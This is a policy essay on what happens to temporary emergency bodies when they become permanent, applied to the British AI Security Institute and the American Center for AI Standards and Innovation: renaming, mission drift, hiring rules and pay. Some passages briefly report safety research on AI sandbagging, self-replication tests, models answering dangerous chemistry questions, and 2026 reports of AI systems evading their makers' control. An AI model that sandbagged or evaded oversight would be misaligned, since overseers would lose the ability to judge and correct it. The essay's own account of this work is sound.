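CDC's *The History of Malaria in the United States* records that much of the center's early work was still malaria control. In 1947 the center and 13 southeastern states began a campaign to eradicate the disease. Alexander Langmuir arrived in 1949 to head the epidemiology branch, started checking reported cases, and found that malaria had all but vanished from the country. The center had not known how little malaria was left, and malaria control was still the largest item in its budget.

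The center had other work to move on to at that point, whereas a body with only one task would have had to close or find reasons to doubt the count. Langmuir made disease tracking the center's main method. In 1951, when the Korean War had raised fears of biological attack, the center began training a corps of epidemic investigators, which still exists. The center is now the main American agency for public health.

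### The US Digital Service

In October 2013 HealthCare.gov, the website where Americans were to buy health insurance under President Barack Obama's reforms, failed at its launch. A small taskforce of engineers, some from technology companies, repaired it over the following months. Obama founded the US Digital Service in 2014 to make the taskforce's way of working permanent, so that other agencies could get the same help before their systems failed.

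The service deliberately kept some of a taskforce's freedoms. Its engineers served terms of up to four years, which made it easier to recruit people who did not want a government career, and its place in the White House helped it get attention from much larger departments. It improved online services for veterans, helped build a free portal for filing taxes, and changed how agencies buy technology, according to Fox 13 News' *DOGE workers quit*. For about ten years, under presidents of both parties, the service largely kept doing the work Obama had founded it to do.

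On 20 January 2025, the first day of his new term, President Trump renamed the United States Digital Service the US DOGE Service, after the Department of Government Efficiency. His order kept the service's official purpose, modernizing federal technology, close to the old one. But it also told agencies to give the service full access to their unclassified records and computer systems. The order created a temporary organization inside the service, to last until 4 July 2026, so in effect the permanent body now housed a new taskforce that shared its name.

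The new leadership repurposed the service. According to an NPR report carried by Michigan Public (2025), Musk's unit had laid off thousands of federal workers and moved to dismantle entire agencies. Goldman (2025), in *Elon Musk overhauled the Obama-era Digital Services agency*, found former employees who saw this as a betrayal of the original mission.

The service lost about three in five of its civil servants within six weeks. It had about 100 before the change, and the new leadership dismissed 40 of them, according to Simon (2025) in *Former USDS Employees Exit DOGE Amid Sweeping Changes*. On 25 February another 21 resigned together, most of them software engineers and product managers. In their letter to the White House chief of staff, quoted in CBS News' *21 DOGE staffers, whose employment predated Musk agency, resign*, they refused to use their skills to "compromise core government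 systems" or endanger Americans' data. They also complained about how the new leadership had re-interviewed them for their own jobs, as Nextgov's *21 legacy USDS staffers resign rather than work for DOGE* (2025) reported.

Musk dismissed them as "Democrat political holdovers". A more serious defense of the change is that the service belonged to the president's own office, and voters had just elected a president who promised to cut the government, so its staff had no right to continue the previous president's projects. That is a fair account of the law. It also means that, even after ten years of good work, the service was protected only by each new president's willingness to leave it alone.

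Resignation was also a weak defense. It kept the engineers from taking part in work they objected to, but it didn't stop the work, and it left fewer people inside who remembered the original purpose. Resignations would probably have the same effect at an AI institute. If half of its testers left in protest at a new direction, ministers would lose the testers' skills but keep the institute's name, its secure computers and, unless the developers withdrew, its agreements with them.

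### Which freedoms lasted

Five full years have passed only in the two older cases. For the others, the table gives the position so far.

| Body | What lasted | What ended | The original task afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSRD, closed 1947 | Contract terms, review by outside experts | Unpaid division heads, direct access to the president, central direction | By 1952, separate agencies were paying for weapons and medical research. |
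| Vaccine Taskforce, absorbed 2022 | The duty to buy vaccines | The separate unit and its outside leadership | After four years the work continues in three bodies, and Bingham disputes that Britain is ready for another pandemic. |
| Malaria Control in War Areas, widened 1946 | Staff, base in Atlanta, ties to state health departments | The wartime reason for federal mosquito control | By 1951 the United States had eliminated malaria. |
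| US Digital Service, repurposed 2025 | Place in the White House, now with wider access to agencies' systems | Most of the original staff | Within a year the tax agency had dropped the free filing portal. |

Freedoms written into procedures lasted longer than those that depended on particular people. Lawyers at the wartime Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) drafted clauses on who would own inventions and how to repay universities for overheads, and other agencies could copy them. NIH had panels of outside scientists judge applications, much as the wartime medical committee had done. OSRD director Vannevar Bush's access to President Roosevelt could not be copied because it came from personal trust.

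On this evidence, the British institute's test methods and Inspect software are probably its most durable products. Its informal access to the prime minister and the heads of AI companies is more like Bush's position. Such access can be more useful than any procedure while it lasts, but a successor may not inherit it.

Some freedoms were lost gradually, without anyone deciding to end them. Allen recalls that in the early years at NIH, he and a few other officials could agree on a new grants policy and issue it within weeks. By 1980 the same step took months and sometimes years. Allen called the early period a golden age but thought its end was natural, because the programs had become so large and complex. Success can therefore slow a permanent body, since more money brings more people with a legitimate claim to be consulted.

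The Digital Service is the exception in the table because its powers grew while its purpose changed. People who want to protect an institute often ask for it to have more powers, such as a legal right to examine models, but the institute keeps those powers when its leadership changes. A future government that wanted to favor certain companies, or to use access to unreleased models for its own ends, would find a strong institute more useful than a weak one. This is a reason to write limits on a power into the law that grants it, but it hardly justifies leaving an institute with no powers.

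The four cases also differ in who made the decision. Bush, who headed OSRD, wanted it closed. Mountin, who worked in the service that ran the malaria office, found the office a new purpose. Ministers decided the Vaccine Taskforce's future against the advice of its former heads, and Trump changed the Digital Service over the objections of much of its staff. The work seems to have fared better where someone who knew it well shaped the plan, but four cases are far too few to show that this was the reason.

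### The missing failures

The CDC is a poor guide to what usually happens to an emergency office, because people remember its start as a malaria office only now that it is important. ibiblio's *The War Agencies of the Executive Branch of the Federal Government* lists many American bodies from the Second World War that most readers today would not recognize. One is the Combined Food Board, which the United States and Britain set up in June 1942 to share out food supplies, and which ended in June 1946.

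Published histories can mislead readers about how often emergency bodies survive. Suppose governments create 100 such bodies, of which 80 close within five years and 20 survive. Historians write books about 15 of the survivors but only 5 of the bodies that closed. Somebody who read all 20 books would conclude that three-quarters of emergency bodies survive, when the true share is one-fifth. The reader would also learn about the clever decisions of the survivors' founders, but not how many of the closed bodies that nobody wrote about had made the same decisions.

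Agencies that survive also have more opportunity to write their own history. Much of the easily available history of the malaria office comes from the CDC, which has no reason to dwell on the possibility that state health departments could have done the job as well. The record of the Vaccine Taskforce instead favors the temporary body over its replacement, because the best-known witness is a critic of what replaced it.

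These four cases were chosen because their outcomes differ, so they can't show how common each outcome is. Estimating that requires research that follows every agency on a complete list, as statistical studies of agency lifetimes do. Individual histories can show only that an outcome is possible and how it came about. For example, one executive order was enough to turn the Digital Service to other work, and the American AI center has no statute to stop a president from doing the same to it, though the Digital Service's history doesn't show how likely that is.

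### Tasks with and without a finish

OSRD's scientists knew that their work would end with the war. Bush's first condition for any project was that it should help to win the war, so the office gave the atomic bomb priority over advanced rockets, which Bush thought would come too late. Having a known end point settled arguments about priorities during the work and made leading scientists willing to accept disruption that they would not have put up with indefinitely.

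Buying Covid vaccines also had a visible end. The doses had to be ordered and given, and by July 2021 almost 87 percent of adults in England had received at least one. Preparing for the next pandemic has no such end, because success means being ready for something that has not happened. Much of the quarrel between Bingham and the government comes from this difference. Ministers behaved as if the taskforce had largely done its job, which was reasonable if the job was to buy Covid vaccines. Bingham thought the job was lasting preparedness, and from that point of view they had broken up the team halfway through.

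Testing AI models is much more like preparedness than like buying vaccines, because developers keep releasing new models. Testing could conceivably become routine enough to hand to a standards body or a regulator, as happened with ordinary product testing. But no one can name a date or an event that would end the risk itself, the way victory or a fall in malaria cases could end an emergency.

The best argument for making an AI taskforce permanent is that its work has no end point. Closing it after a successful year would be like disbanding a fire brigade because there had been no fires. But the lack of an end point also removes the easiest way to check whether the body is still worth funding. Langmuir could confirm that malaria had gone by counting cases. An AI institute has no such count, and a reassuring test result may only mean that the test was poor. Supporters and critics can therefore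 both interpret a quiet year as confirming what they already believed.

When an agency has no defined end point, its staff also have to argue over priorities without a shared test. OSRD's staff could judge any proposal by whether it would be ready in time to help win the war. Staff at an AI institute might ask whether a project would reduce the risk from advanced models, but that risk includes cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and more, so almost any minister's request can be made to fit.

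## How an organization's mission changes

The meaning of a mission as broad as reducing the risks of advanced AI can change considerably while its wording stays the same. Mission drift is a gradual change in what an organization works towards, without an open decision to change it. Critics often use the term for any change they dislike, even one a minister has publicly announced. Researchers have described at least four ways a public body can come to pursue new goals, and only some of them are drift.

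### Rules that become ends

Goal displacement occurs when a means to a purpose replaces the purpose itself. In *Bureaucratic Structure and Personality* (1940), the American sociologist Robert Merton explained how this happens to conscientious officials. A large office needs predictable staff, so it trains and rewards them for following rules. After some years they value the rules for their own sake, and they apply them even in unforeseen cases where doing so defeats the rules' purpose. Merton's example was Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian pilot who flew Richard Byrd over the South Pole. American officials refused Balchen citizenship because he had not lived in the United States for five years without a break, even though he had spent part of that time in Antarctica on Byrd's American expedition.

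Robert Michels had found something similar among leaders rather than clerks. His *Political Parties* (1911) is mainly about the German Social Democrats, who had set out to overturn the existing order. To fight elections, the party hired officials, ran newspapers and built up funds. Its leaders then had something to lose, so they avoided actions, such as a general strike, that might provoke the state into banning the party again.

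An AI institute could drift from its safety mission by treating test scores as its product. Max Fenkell of Scale AI, which builds tests with the American center, says that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). This means the models learn the test rather than the skill. Staff who kept reporting scores from such a test would be following their procedure correctly but learning very little about the risk.

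### Support at a price

Co-optation is a bargain, often unspoken, in which an organization gives outsiders a share in its decisions so that they will support it or stop threatening it. Philip Selznick described it in *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949), a study of the Tennessee Valley Authority. Congress created the authority in 1933 to build dams, sell cheap electricity and develop a poor region. Private power companies fought it from the start.

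The authority needed local support in the valley, so it ran its farm program through the state agricultural colleges and their advisers. The colleges and advisers had close ties to the Farm Bureau, an association that mostly represented better-off farmers. These allies defended the authority's electricity business and in return shaped its farm policy. The authority did little for poor tenant farmers, obstructed other federal agencies that were trying to help them, and gave up much of the public land it had planned to keep around its reservoirs.

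Nobody at the authority announced a new purpose. Detecting co-optation therefore requires looking for an outside group that could hurt the organization and has gained a say in its work. Developers could hurt an AI institute badly by withholding their models. If they began to influence which dangers the institute tested for, that would be co-optation, even if it carried out every test properly.

### A finished task

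Goal succession happens when an organization completes its task and adopts another. President Roosevelt founded the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis in 1938 to fight polio. It raised money through the March of Dimes and paid for Jonas Salk's vaccine, which proved effective in a large trial in 1954. David Sills interviewed the foundation's local volunteers for *The Volunteers* (1957), which appeared while the foundation was still deciding what to do next. He expected it to survive because many of the volunteers already thought it could take on other diseases. In 1958 the foundation turned to birth defects and arthritis. The CDC had also adopted new goals when malaria disappeared from the United States.

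Other organizations find no worthy goal to replace their first one. The Townsend movement campaigned for old-age pensions in the 1930s and lost most of its members after the United States introduced Social Security. In *Organizational Transformation* (1955), Sheldon Messinger described how its remaining leaders sold vitamins and held social events to keep its clubs going.

### New orders from a sponsor

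Sponsors can also announce a new purpose. *The Dynamics of Political Control of the Bureaucracy* (Wood and Waterman, 1991) tracked the output of seven American agencies under Presidents Carter and Reagan and found that all seven responded to political pressure. New appointees had the largest effect, ahead of budgets, legislation and reorganizations, so outsiders may learn more from a change of director than from a change of name. The takeover of the US Digital Service in 2025 is an extreme case.

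Open redefinition differs from drift because a named person has decided to change the mission and has to defend that decision. A yearly review of what staff work on might catch displacement or co-optation early, but it would not stop a minister who is entitled to change the purpose. The processes can overlap, since ministers sometimes announce as a decision a change that staff had already drifted into.

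### The ageing argument

One well-known theory holds that public bodies lose their purpose simply by getting older. Marver Bernstein set it out in *Regulating Business by Independent Commission* (1955), a study of American regulators such as the Interstate Commerce Commission, which oversaw the railroads. Anthony Downs extended it to government offices in general in *Inside Bureaucracy* (1967). The argument has four premises:

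1. People who care intensely about a problem found the agency and staff it.
2. The crisis passes and the public loses interest, which leaves the agency alone with the industry it deals with.
3. Staff who have built careers there start to treat the agency's survival as a goal.
4. They avoid decisions that could provoke powerful opponents, and the agency grows cautious.

The claim about zealous founders fits the British institute well. In April 2023 Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, published an essay in the Financial Times about the dangers of a race to "God-like AI", and two months later the government chose him to chair its taskforce. The AI Security Institute still listed him as chair in mid-2026, so the founders had not yet given way to the career administrators Downs expected. The claim fits the American center less well. The center had committed people too, but its host, NIST, was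 already over 120 years old, and most of its staff see themselves as measurement scientists.

The premise that attention fades assumes a single crisis, which describes the Vaccine Taskforce well enough. In AI, each generation of models can renew the alarm, so political attention has swung back and forth instead. In a February 2025 speech in Munich, Peter Kyle, then the British technology secretary, called AI a once-in-a-generation opportunity and said "we reject the doomsayers and the pessimists", though he added that Britain first had to mitigate the risks. By October 2026 the minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, was calling public safety a "non-negotiable priority" and asking for machines that leave human beings in charge. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) also promised to legislate "wherever necessary". Bernstein regarded public attention as protection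 for an agency, but attention from ministers can also bring new instructions. Both institutes got their new names in 2025, when ministers were very interested in AI, mostly for the sake of growth.

Survival becomes a goal for some organizations, but not all. Under its chairman, the economist Alfred Kahn, the Civil Aeronautics Board campaigned in the late 1970s to end the controls on American air fares and routes that it had run since 1938. Congress agreed, and the board closed at the end of 1984. Vannevar Bush also wanted to close the wartime research office he directed. Technical staff at an AI institute have less reason than most officials to protect their employer, since many could earn more at an AI company. Their managers, and the ministers who boast about the institute, have more to lose if it closes.

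The evidence for growing caution is also mixed. The Federal Trade Commission was 55 years old in 1969, when a panel of lawyers and a group of students working for the consumer advocate Ralph Nader both criticized it as passive. New leaders then made it so aggressive that Congress restricted its powers in 1980. Downs allowed for such cases when he wrote that organizations become more conservative with age unless they grow very fast or replace many of their people. The British institute has grown fast since 2023, so by Downs's reasoning it shouldn't have become cautious yet.

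The ageing argument is better as a forecast than as an account of what has happened so far. Bernstein described changes that took decades, but the British institute was only 15 months old when "safety" was removed from its name, and the American one was about 19 months old.

### Why an older body may hold firmer

Selznick later took a more hopeful view of permanence. *Leadership in Administration* (1957) distinguishes an organization, a tool that people discard when it stops being useful, from an institution, which they have come to value for itself. An organization becomes an institution through many small commitments. It recruits people who believe in its work, trains them in a particular way of doing it, and builds a reputation that they don't want to lose. These staff notice when a sponsor asks for something that conflicts with the organization's purpose, and they have reasons to object.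 A new body has made few of these commitments, so whoever controls its budget can more easily change its mission.

The political scientist James Q. Wilson made a similar case in *Bureaucracy* (1989). He said an agency has a sense of mission when its managers and front-line staff share and warmly endorse a view of its main task. The US Forest Service is one of the best examples. Its rangers worked alone, far from headquarters, among local ranchers and loggers who wanted favors. They still made similar decisions because they had trained as foresters and moved between posts often enough to identify with the service more than with any one district.

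Selznick's and Wilson's examples have a weakness, because agencies that lost their purpose and closed are rarely held up as models of a strong mission. Both writers also saw that a strong mission has a drawback, since staff who believe in their main task tend to neglect any other. A firm purpose can therefore make an agency slow to notice that the problem has changed. That would be a serious fault in an AI institute, where the right priority might be cyberattacks one year and AI systems that evade control the next.

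The two sides were partly describing different situations. Bernstein's commissions faced one well-organized industry that had a lot to gain from lenient rulings. The Forest Service had its own profession and dealt with a wide range of people. The AI institutes are somewhere in between. They depend on a handful of companies for access, as Bernstein would have feared. But most of them cannot block a product, so a company gains less by influencing them than by influencing a regulator, though it could still gain a favorable report to show customers and ministers.

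### From safety to security in Britain

Kyle announced the British institute's new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. It would gain a criminal misuse team working with the Home Office, the interior ministry. Kyle also said the institute's work "won't change".

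The AI Security Institute published a new research agenda, *Our Research Agenda*, on 6 May 2025, according to the trade association techUK (2025). The table compares it with the government's founding paper of November 2023.

| Subject | Founding paper, November 2023 | Research agenda, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Bias and discrimination | Part of an early testing priority | Not among the six risk areas |
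| Manipulation of people | Part of the same priority | A risk area of its own, including emotional attachment to chatbots |
| Wider effects on society | Privacy, democracy, trust in institutions | Overreliance on AI, job losses, unstable markets, failures in vital infrastructure |
| Crime | Cybercrime | Cyber misuse, plus a separate area for other crimes such as fraud |
| Chemical and biological dangers | Testing priority | Risk area, with the details kept secret |
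| Loss of control | Testing priority | Risk area, with added research on controlling and aligning AI systems |

Bias was the only subject that clearly disappeared. In the written statement *AI Security Institute*, Kyle (2025) said that the new name better reflected "the priorities they have always focussed on". That was wrong about bias, because the UK government had planned in 2023 to test for biased outputs and systemic discrimination. The Guardian also reported in February 2024 that the institute's early findings included racial bias in image generators. Freedom of speech had not been a testing priority, so ruling it out did not change what the institute tested. The exclusion may have been a signal to Washington. US Vice President JD Vance attacked European governments for restricting speech on the day of Kyle's announcement, at the same conference where Kyle made it.

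In a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) gave three reasons for the change: it met "public expectations" of such a body, AI abilities relevant to national security had risen clearly over 18 months, and other parts of the department already dealt with bias. The letter included no evidence of what the public expected. The point about national security was sound and supported more work on weapons and hacking, but it did not by itself require less work on anything else.

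The argument that others were handling bias was weaker than it sounded. Kyle named the Fairness Innovation Challenge, a competition for ways to reduce discrimination by AI systems, which had offered up to £400,000 in 2023. The institute has £66 million a year. The department that ran the competition no longer exists. When the UK government divided up that department's duties in July 2026, it gave online safety and disinformation to the culture department and AI strategy to the Cabinet Office, but did not mention AI bias.

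The founding paper contained a better defense. In 2023 the government wanted the institute to do research that nobody else could or would do. University researchers can study biased hiring software without secret knowledge or early access to a model, but they can't easily test whether an unreleased model would help someone make a nerve agent. The institute had about a hundred technical staff, so it couldn't study everything. A contributor to Tech Policy Press objected that bias and discrimination are AI's most documented harms, and that governments now study only what threatens the state. That describes the choice fairly, but it doesn't show that the institute was the right place to study bias and discrimination.

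The institute kept more of its work on loss of control than its new name suggested. Kyle's statement cited a warning from the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review led by Yoshua Bengio, that risks could come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them. The institute built 50 tests of the skills a system would need to copy itself across the internet without help. It planned others for "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately performs badly to hide what it can do. Its alignment team wrote on the forum LessWrong that no known technique would reliably control AI once it reached roughly human-level general ability. The AI Security Institute explained that the team planned to break the problem into smaller ones that mathematicians and computer scientists could work on. The UK government announced the first grant fund under the new name in *Cutting-Edge Research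 on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund*. The fund paid up to £200,000 per project, and its topics included human oversight of capable systems.

This work survived the change of name and the move to the Cabinet Office. In November 2026 the institute said current safety methods had "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable proof they would work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Over those 21 months, ministers' language changed more than the institute's research did. This weakly supports Selznick and Wilson, since ministers could have cut the research but chose to fund it.

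The British institute was to work with the Ministry of Defence's laboratory just as AI companies were moving into military work. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an American research group, welcomed tests of the dangers of military AI but feared that superficial ones would give unsafe systems a "clean chit" in the name of security. Khlaaf wanted evaluators to avoid partnerships with industry. The government had announced an agreement with Anthropic in the same press release as the British institute's new name, although a different unit was responsible for the agreement.

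The British change was mainly open redefinition, since a minister announced it, explained it to Parliament and named the excluded subjects. It was not goal succession, because nobody claimed to have solved bias. The joint team with the Home Office slightly resembles co-optation, because it gave a powerful department a say in part of the research and a reason to defend the institute. But proving co-optation would require evidence that the institute offered this work in return for support, and the public record contains none.

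A smaller change came closer to mission drift. The institute was founded to minimise surprise. Its mission today, according to the AI Security Institute, is "to equip governments with a scientific understanding" of advanced AI's risks. Kyle's announcement did not mention this change. The new mission is easier to fulfil, because the institute can do so by sending ministers excellent reports, even if the country is still taken by surprise.

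### From safety to standards in the United States

The American change went further because it altered whom the institute served. In May 2024, NIST had based the US AI Safety Institute's strategy on the principles that beneficial AI depends on safety and that safety depends on science. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, he said that "censorship and regulations" had passed as national security for too long. The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) made the center industry's "primary point of contact" in government for testing. The center would help secure commercial AI and enhance American innovation.

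NIST had started to change the institute's agenda before the institute was renamed. In March 2025 it sent new instructions to the outside scientists who worked with the institute. The instructions no longer listed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" among the skills NIST expected, and they included a request for work on "reducing ideological bias", according to EMEA Tribune's *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove ‘Ideological Bias’*, a reprint of a Wired report. NIST also removed the task of developing tools to trace the origin of content and label synthetic material.

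Bias thus stayed on the American agenda, but the word now meant political slant in a model's answers. Under the Biden administration it had mostly meant unfair treatment of groups of people. That older meaning may survive. In 2026 NIST relaunched the consortium of outside organizations that supports this work, also without "safety" in its name. FedScoop reported that one of the consortium's six working groups covers bias and the limitations of generative tools. NIST expected much of the consortium's earlier work to continue, with innovation, investment and adoption added.

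Observers disagreed about how much had changed. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" (quoted in MacKenzie, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). Carvao (2025), writing for Harvard's Kennedy School, saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability to speed and global competition.

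Carson was largely right about the daily work. DualChem, a set of 600 questions that tests how much models help novices with chemistry that could be used for good or harm, came out in October 2026. It grew out of an agreement that Scale AI and the institute announced in February 2025, so the project outlasted two changes to the institute's name. DualChem showed that models often recognized that a question could be dangerous and answered it anyway, which is the kind of finding the original institute would have wanted. Carvao was right about the official purpose, since a body that both promotes an industry and tests its products has to decide which comes first when the two conflict.

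This was also an open redefinition, and a more thorough one than Britain's. It made later co-optation more likely, because companies with a designated contact in government will use it to say which tests they find burdensome. The center's staff now have an official reason to listen to them, but Lutnick's statement gave the companies no formal share in the center's decisions, so the center has not reached the position of the Tennessee Valley Authority.

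The most important omission in the American list of tasks may be loss of control. The department told the center to focus on "demonstrable risks", giving cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples. The center could reasonably have read this to include systems that escape their operators, but in mid-2025 there were few demonstrations of that danger outside laboratories. A focus on demonstrable risks is a sensible guard against speculation, though it tends to postpone work on a new danger until somebody has run into it. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) recounts that in September 2026, after reports of AI systems evading their makers' control, President Trump asked leading companies for "tremendous self-policing". By then the center had stopped publishing its research, so outsiders could not tell whether its staff had been testing for loss of control.

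## Recruiting and keeping technical staff

An AI institute needs specialists to carry out whatever mission ministers give it, but ordinary government recruitment is usually too slow and pays too little to compete with AI developers for them. A taskforce can avoid many of the usual rules for a year or two, but some of those exemptions expire.

### Why experts join a taskforce

Urgency gives officials a lawful reason to appoint someone without a public contest, and experts a reason to accept. Kate Bingham chaired the Vaccine Taskforce without pay for about seven months, which few people could do for ten years. A researcher who left a job paying £250,000 a year for a government post paying £145,000 would give up £105,000 in one year and over £1 million in ten.

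Secondment further reduces what experts give up to join, because they keep their contract with a university or company and return after an agreed period in government. Special pay is also easier to arrange for a temporary team, because a treasury has less reason to object to a high salary that will soon end than to a permanent one that other officials will want too.

AI specialists remain hard to recruit after a taskforce becomes a permanent agency. *Exceptions to recruitment on merit*, a guide by the Civil Service Commission, which regulates British government recruitment, gives two reasons for hiring outside the normal rules. One is a brief need, such as for extra statisticians during a census. The other is that the Civil Service "simply struggles to recruit" in some fields, including AI. A permanent AI institute has this second problem, but most of the exceptions open to it suit brief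 needs.

### Britain's route around open competition

Section 10 of the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010 requires departments to choose civil servants on merit, through fair and open competition. The Civil Service Commission's *Recruitment Principles 2018* requires a department to advertise the post, have a panel of at least two people assess every candidate against the published criteria, and offer the job to the candidate the panel ranks highest. The department needs the Commission's approval to pay more than 20 percent above the advertised salary. For a post advertised at £100,000, it can therefore offer up to £120,000 without approval, which leaves little room to match a rival offer.

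Section 12 of the Act lets the Civil Service Commission exempt an appointment from this process when the needs of the Civil Service justify it. The Commission's *Exceptions*, a page updated in August 2026, lists ten kinds of exemption. An AI taskforce can use the ones for temporary appointments, secondments and highly specialist skills that the Civil Service lacks. Each allows an appointment of up to two years.

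Departments can apply these exceptions to less senior staff themselves, but they need the Commission's approval in advance for anyone at director grade (Pay Band 2) or on equivalent pay. The threshold was £88,000 in 2018 and is probably about £100,000 now, since the pay range in the 2026 advertisement for the institute's director started there. A research engineer at the institute can earn as much as a director elsewhere in government, so the institute would have to seek approval for one engineer after another.

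The institute took this problem to the Commission in 2024. According to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026), the people the institute wanted were used to starting work about a week after applying. The two bodies worked out a pilot of "class approvals", in which the Commission sets conditions for a type of post and the department can then fill several such posts without seeking approval for each person. The institute had to put candidates through multiple technical and behavioral interviews and report regularly on whom it had appointed. The Commission was satisfied enough to expand the pilot, increase the number of exceptions the department could make, and offer the arrangement to other organizations.

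A special favor to one team thus became a procedure that others can use. In earlier emergency bodies, freedoms set out in procedures lasted longer than those that depended on particular people.

The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (2025) lists 33 appointments that departments reported between April and October 2025. The institute relied heavily on the new route, making 15 of these appointments, all temporary and for 24 months. They included its head of testing, head of alignment and chief information security officer. The other 18 people, most of them lawyers, were on secondment and could return to their employers. The list omits names that the government keeps confidential, so the institute's total may be higher.

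By then the institute, which had grown out of the British taskforce, was about two years old and had a published research agenda and no planned end. It was still filling some of its most important technical posts under a rule for urgent or short-term needs, and many of its experts became permanent staff well after the organization itself became permanent.

Extending one of these contracts beyond two years requires the Commission's approval, as does giving the same person another exception within 12 months. Departments can convert temporary staff to permanent ones after a year only in junior administrative and industrial grades, or under a separate scheme for people with difficult life circumstances. A research engineer whose term is ending must therefore win an open competition, get an extension or leave. The earliest of the 15 terms should end around spring 2027.

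An open competition is a hurdle for temporary staff because the panel has to choose the best candidate, even if that means turning down the person already doing the job. The rule exists to stop ministers from bringing in friends on short contracts and quietly making them permanent.

That worry surfaced in 2024, when newspapers reported that the new Labour government had given civil service posts to people with links to the party. The Commission reviewed the exceptions departments had made that July and August. It found fewer than usual for a two-month period and was largely satisfied with how departments had approved them, though it recommended stricter checks. The science department (DSIT), which then housed the institute, explained in its *Response* to a question about its own appointments that many of its recent exceptions were technical staff for the institute. AI researchers and political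 allies were entering government by the same legal route, so a scandal about one group could make it harder to hire the other.

The British institute's hiring freedoms differ in how long they last:

| Freedom | What it allows | When it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary appointment | Hiring without open competition when the need is urgent or short | After two years, unless the Commission agrees to more |
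| Secondment | Borrowing someone who keeps another employer | After two years, unless the Commission agrees to more |
| Class approval | Filling several similar posts under one permission | When the Commission stops renewing it |
| Technical allowance | Topping up ordinary civil service pay | No published end date, but the government could withdraw it |
| Sense of emergency | Persuading experts to accept less money | When the experts stop believing in it |

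### What the British institute pays

Most of the AI Security Institute's technical job offers in 2026 offered salaries between £65,000 and £145,000. The institute's advertisement *Misuse Red Team*, which closed in September 2026, breaks the salaries down by level. It was for posts in the team that attacks models' safeguards.

| Level | Base salary | Technical allowance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
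| 3 | £39,850 | £25,150–£35,150 | £65,000–£75,000 |
| 4 | £47,355 | £37,645–£47,645 | £85,000–£95,000 |
| 5 | £61,620 | £43,380–£53,380 | £105,000–£115,000 |
| 6 | £74,605 | £50,395–£60,395 | £125,000–£135,000 |
| 7 | £74,605 | £70,395 | £145,000 |

The base salary is ordinary civil service pay. The allowance makes up between 39 and 50 percent of total pay but doesn't count towards the pension. The institute pays 28.97 percent of base salary into the pension, which comes to about £21,600 a year at the top level. If the full £145,000 counted, it would pay in about £42,000.

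This advertisement came out after the institute moved to the Prime Minister's office, so the move did not end the allowance. But total pay has not kept up with prices. IT Jobs Watch's *Research Scientist- Strategic Awareness*, a copy of a 2025 advertisement, gives the same range of £65,000 to £75,000 for Level 3, with a base salary of £35,720. The base has since risen by £4,130 and the allowance has fallen by the same amount. Staff at that level gained about £1,200 a year in pension contributions, but their total salary did not rise.

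Developers pay much more than the institute. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic often advertised research posts in the United States at base salaries above $300,000. The institute's top technical salary was worth about $195,000 at the exchange rate of late 2026. The comparison is imperfect because London salaries are generally lower than San Francisco ones, but developers may also offer shares, which can be worth more than the salary if the company is growing fast. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in June 2025 that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million, each more than the institute's yearly budget. Meta disputed how common such offers were.

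No government can match what AI developers pay, and the institute doesn't try to. In its job advertisements, it emphasizes early access to unreleased models, influence on ministers and "freedom to pursue research bets without product pressure". These attractions could last as long as the institute does, if developers keep sharing their models and ministers keep listening.

### American hiring rules and the dismissals of 2025

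Most American federal employees are paid on a scale called the General Schedule, on which the highest salary in Washington was $195,200 in 2025. The British institute pays its most senior technical staff almost exactly the same amount. IFP, a Washington think tank, argues that the American center needs to pay about this much for an ordinary researcher and more for team leaders.

The center can recruit technical staff by creating senior scientific and professional posts above the ordinary grades, or by using the "excepted service", federal jobs that agencies can fill without the usual competitive procedure. It can also borrow staff from other federal agencies at those agencies' expense. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act allows loans from universities and nonprofits too, usually for up to two years with a possible extension. The act doesn't cover loans from companies, so OpenAI could not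 lend a researcher this way. IFP considers borrowing a stopgap that would not be enough even for a small center.

The center's budget limits its hiring more than the rules on recruitment and pay do. IFP puts the full cost of a technical employee, including overheads, at about $350,000 a year. At that rate, the center's $15 million for 2026 would pay for about 43 people if the center spent it on nothing else. The bill before Congress would let the center hire up to 15 more specialists outside the normal rules, but it would still have to pay their salaries from its budget.

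Permanent posts in the US government are also less secure at first than their name suggests. New federal employees serve a probationary period, usually one or two years, during which an agency can dismiss them much more easily. The US AI Safety Institute was founded in November 2023 and did most of its early hiring in 2024, so many of its staff were probably still on probation when the Trump administration began dismissing probationary employees across the government in early 2025.

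On 19 February 2025, Bloomberg Government's *Trump Team Plans Mass Firings at Key Agency for AI and Chips* (2025) reported that NIST, the institute's host, was preparing to dismiss as many as 500 probationary employees. Some had already received warnings by word of mouth, though officials had not settled the final number. The same day, Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that the cuts would leave the institute "gutted".

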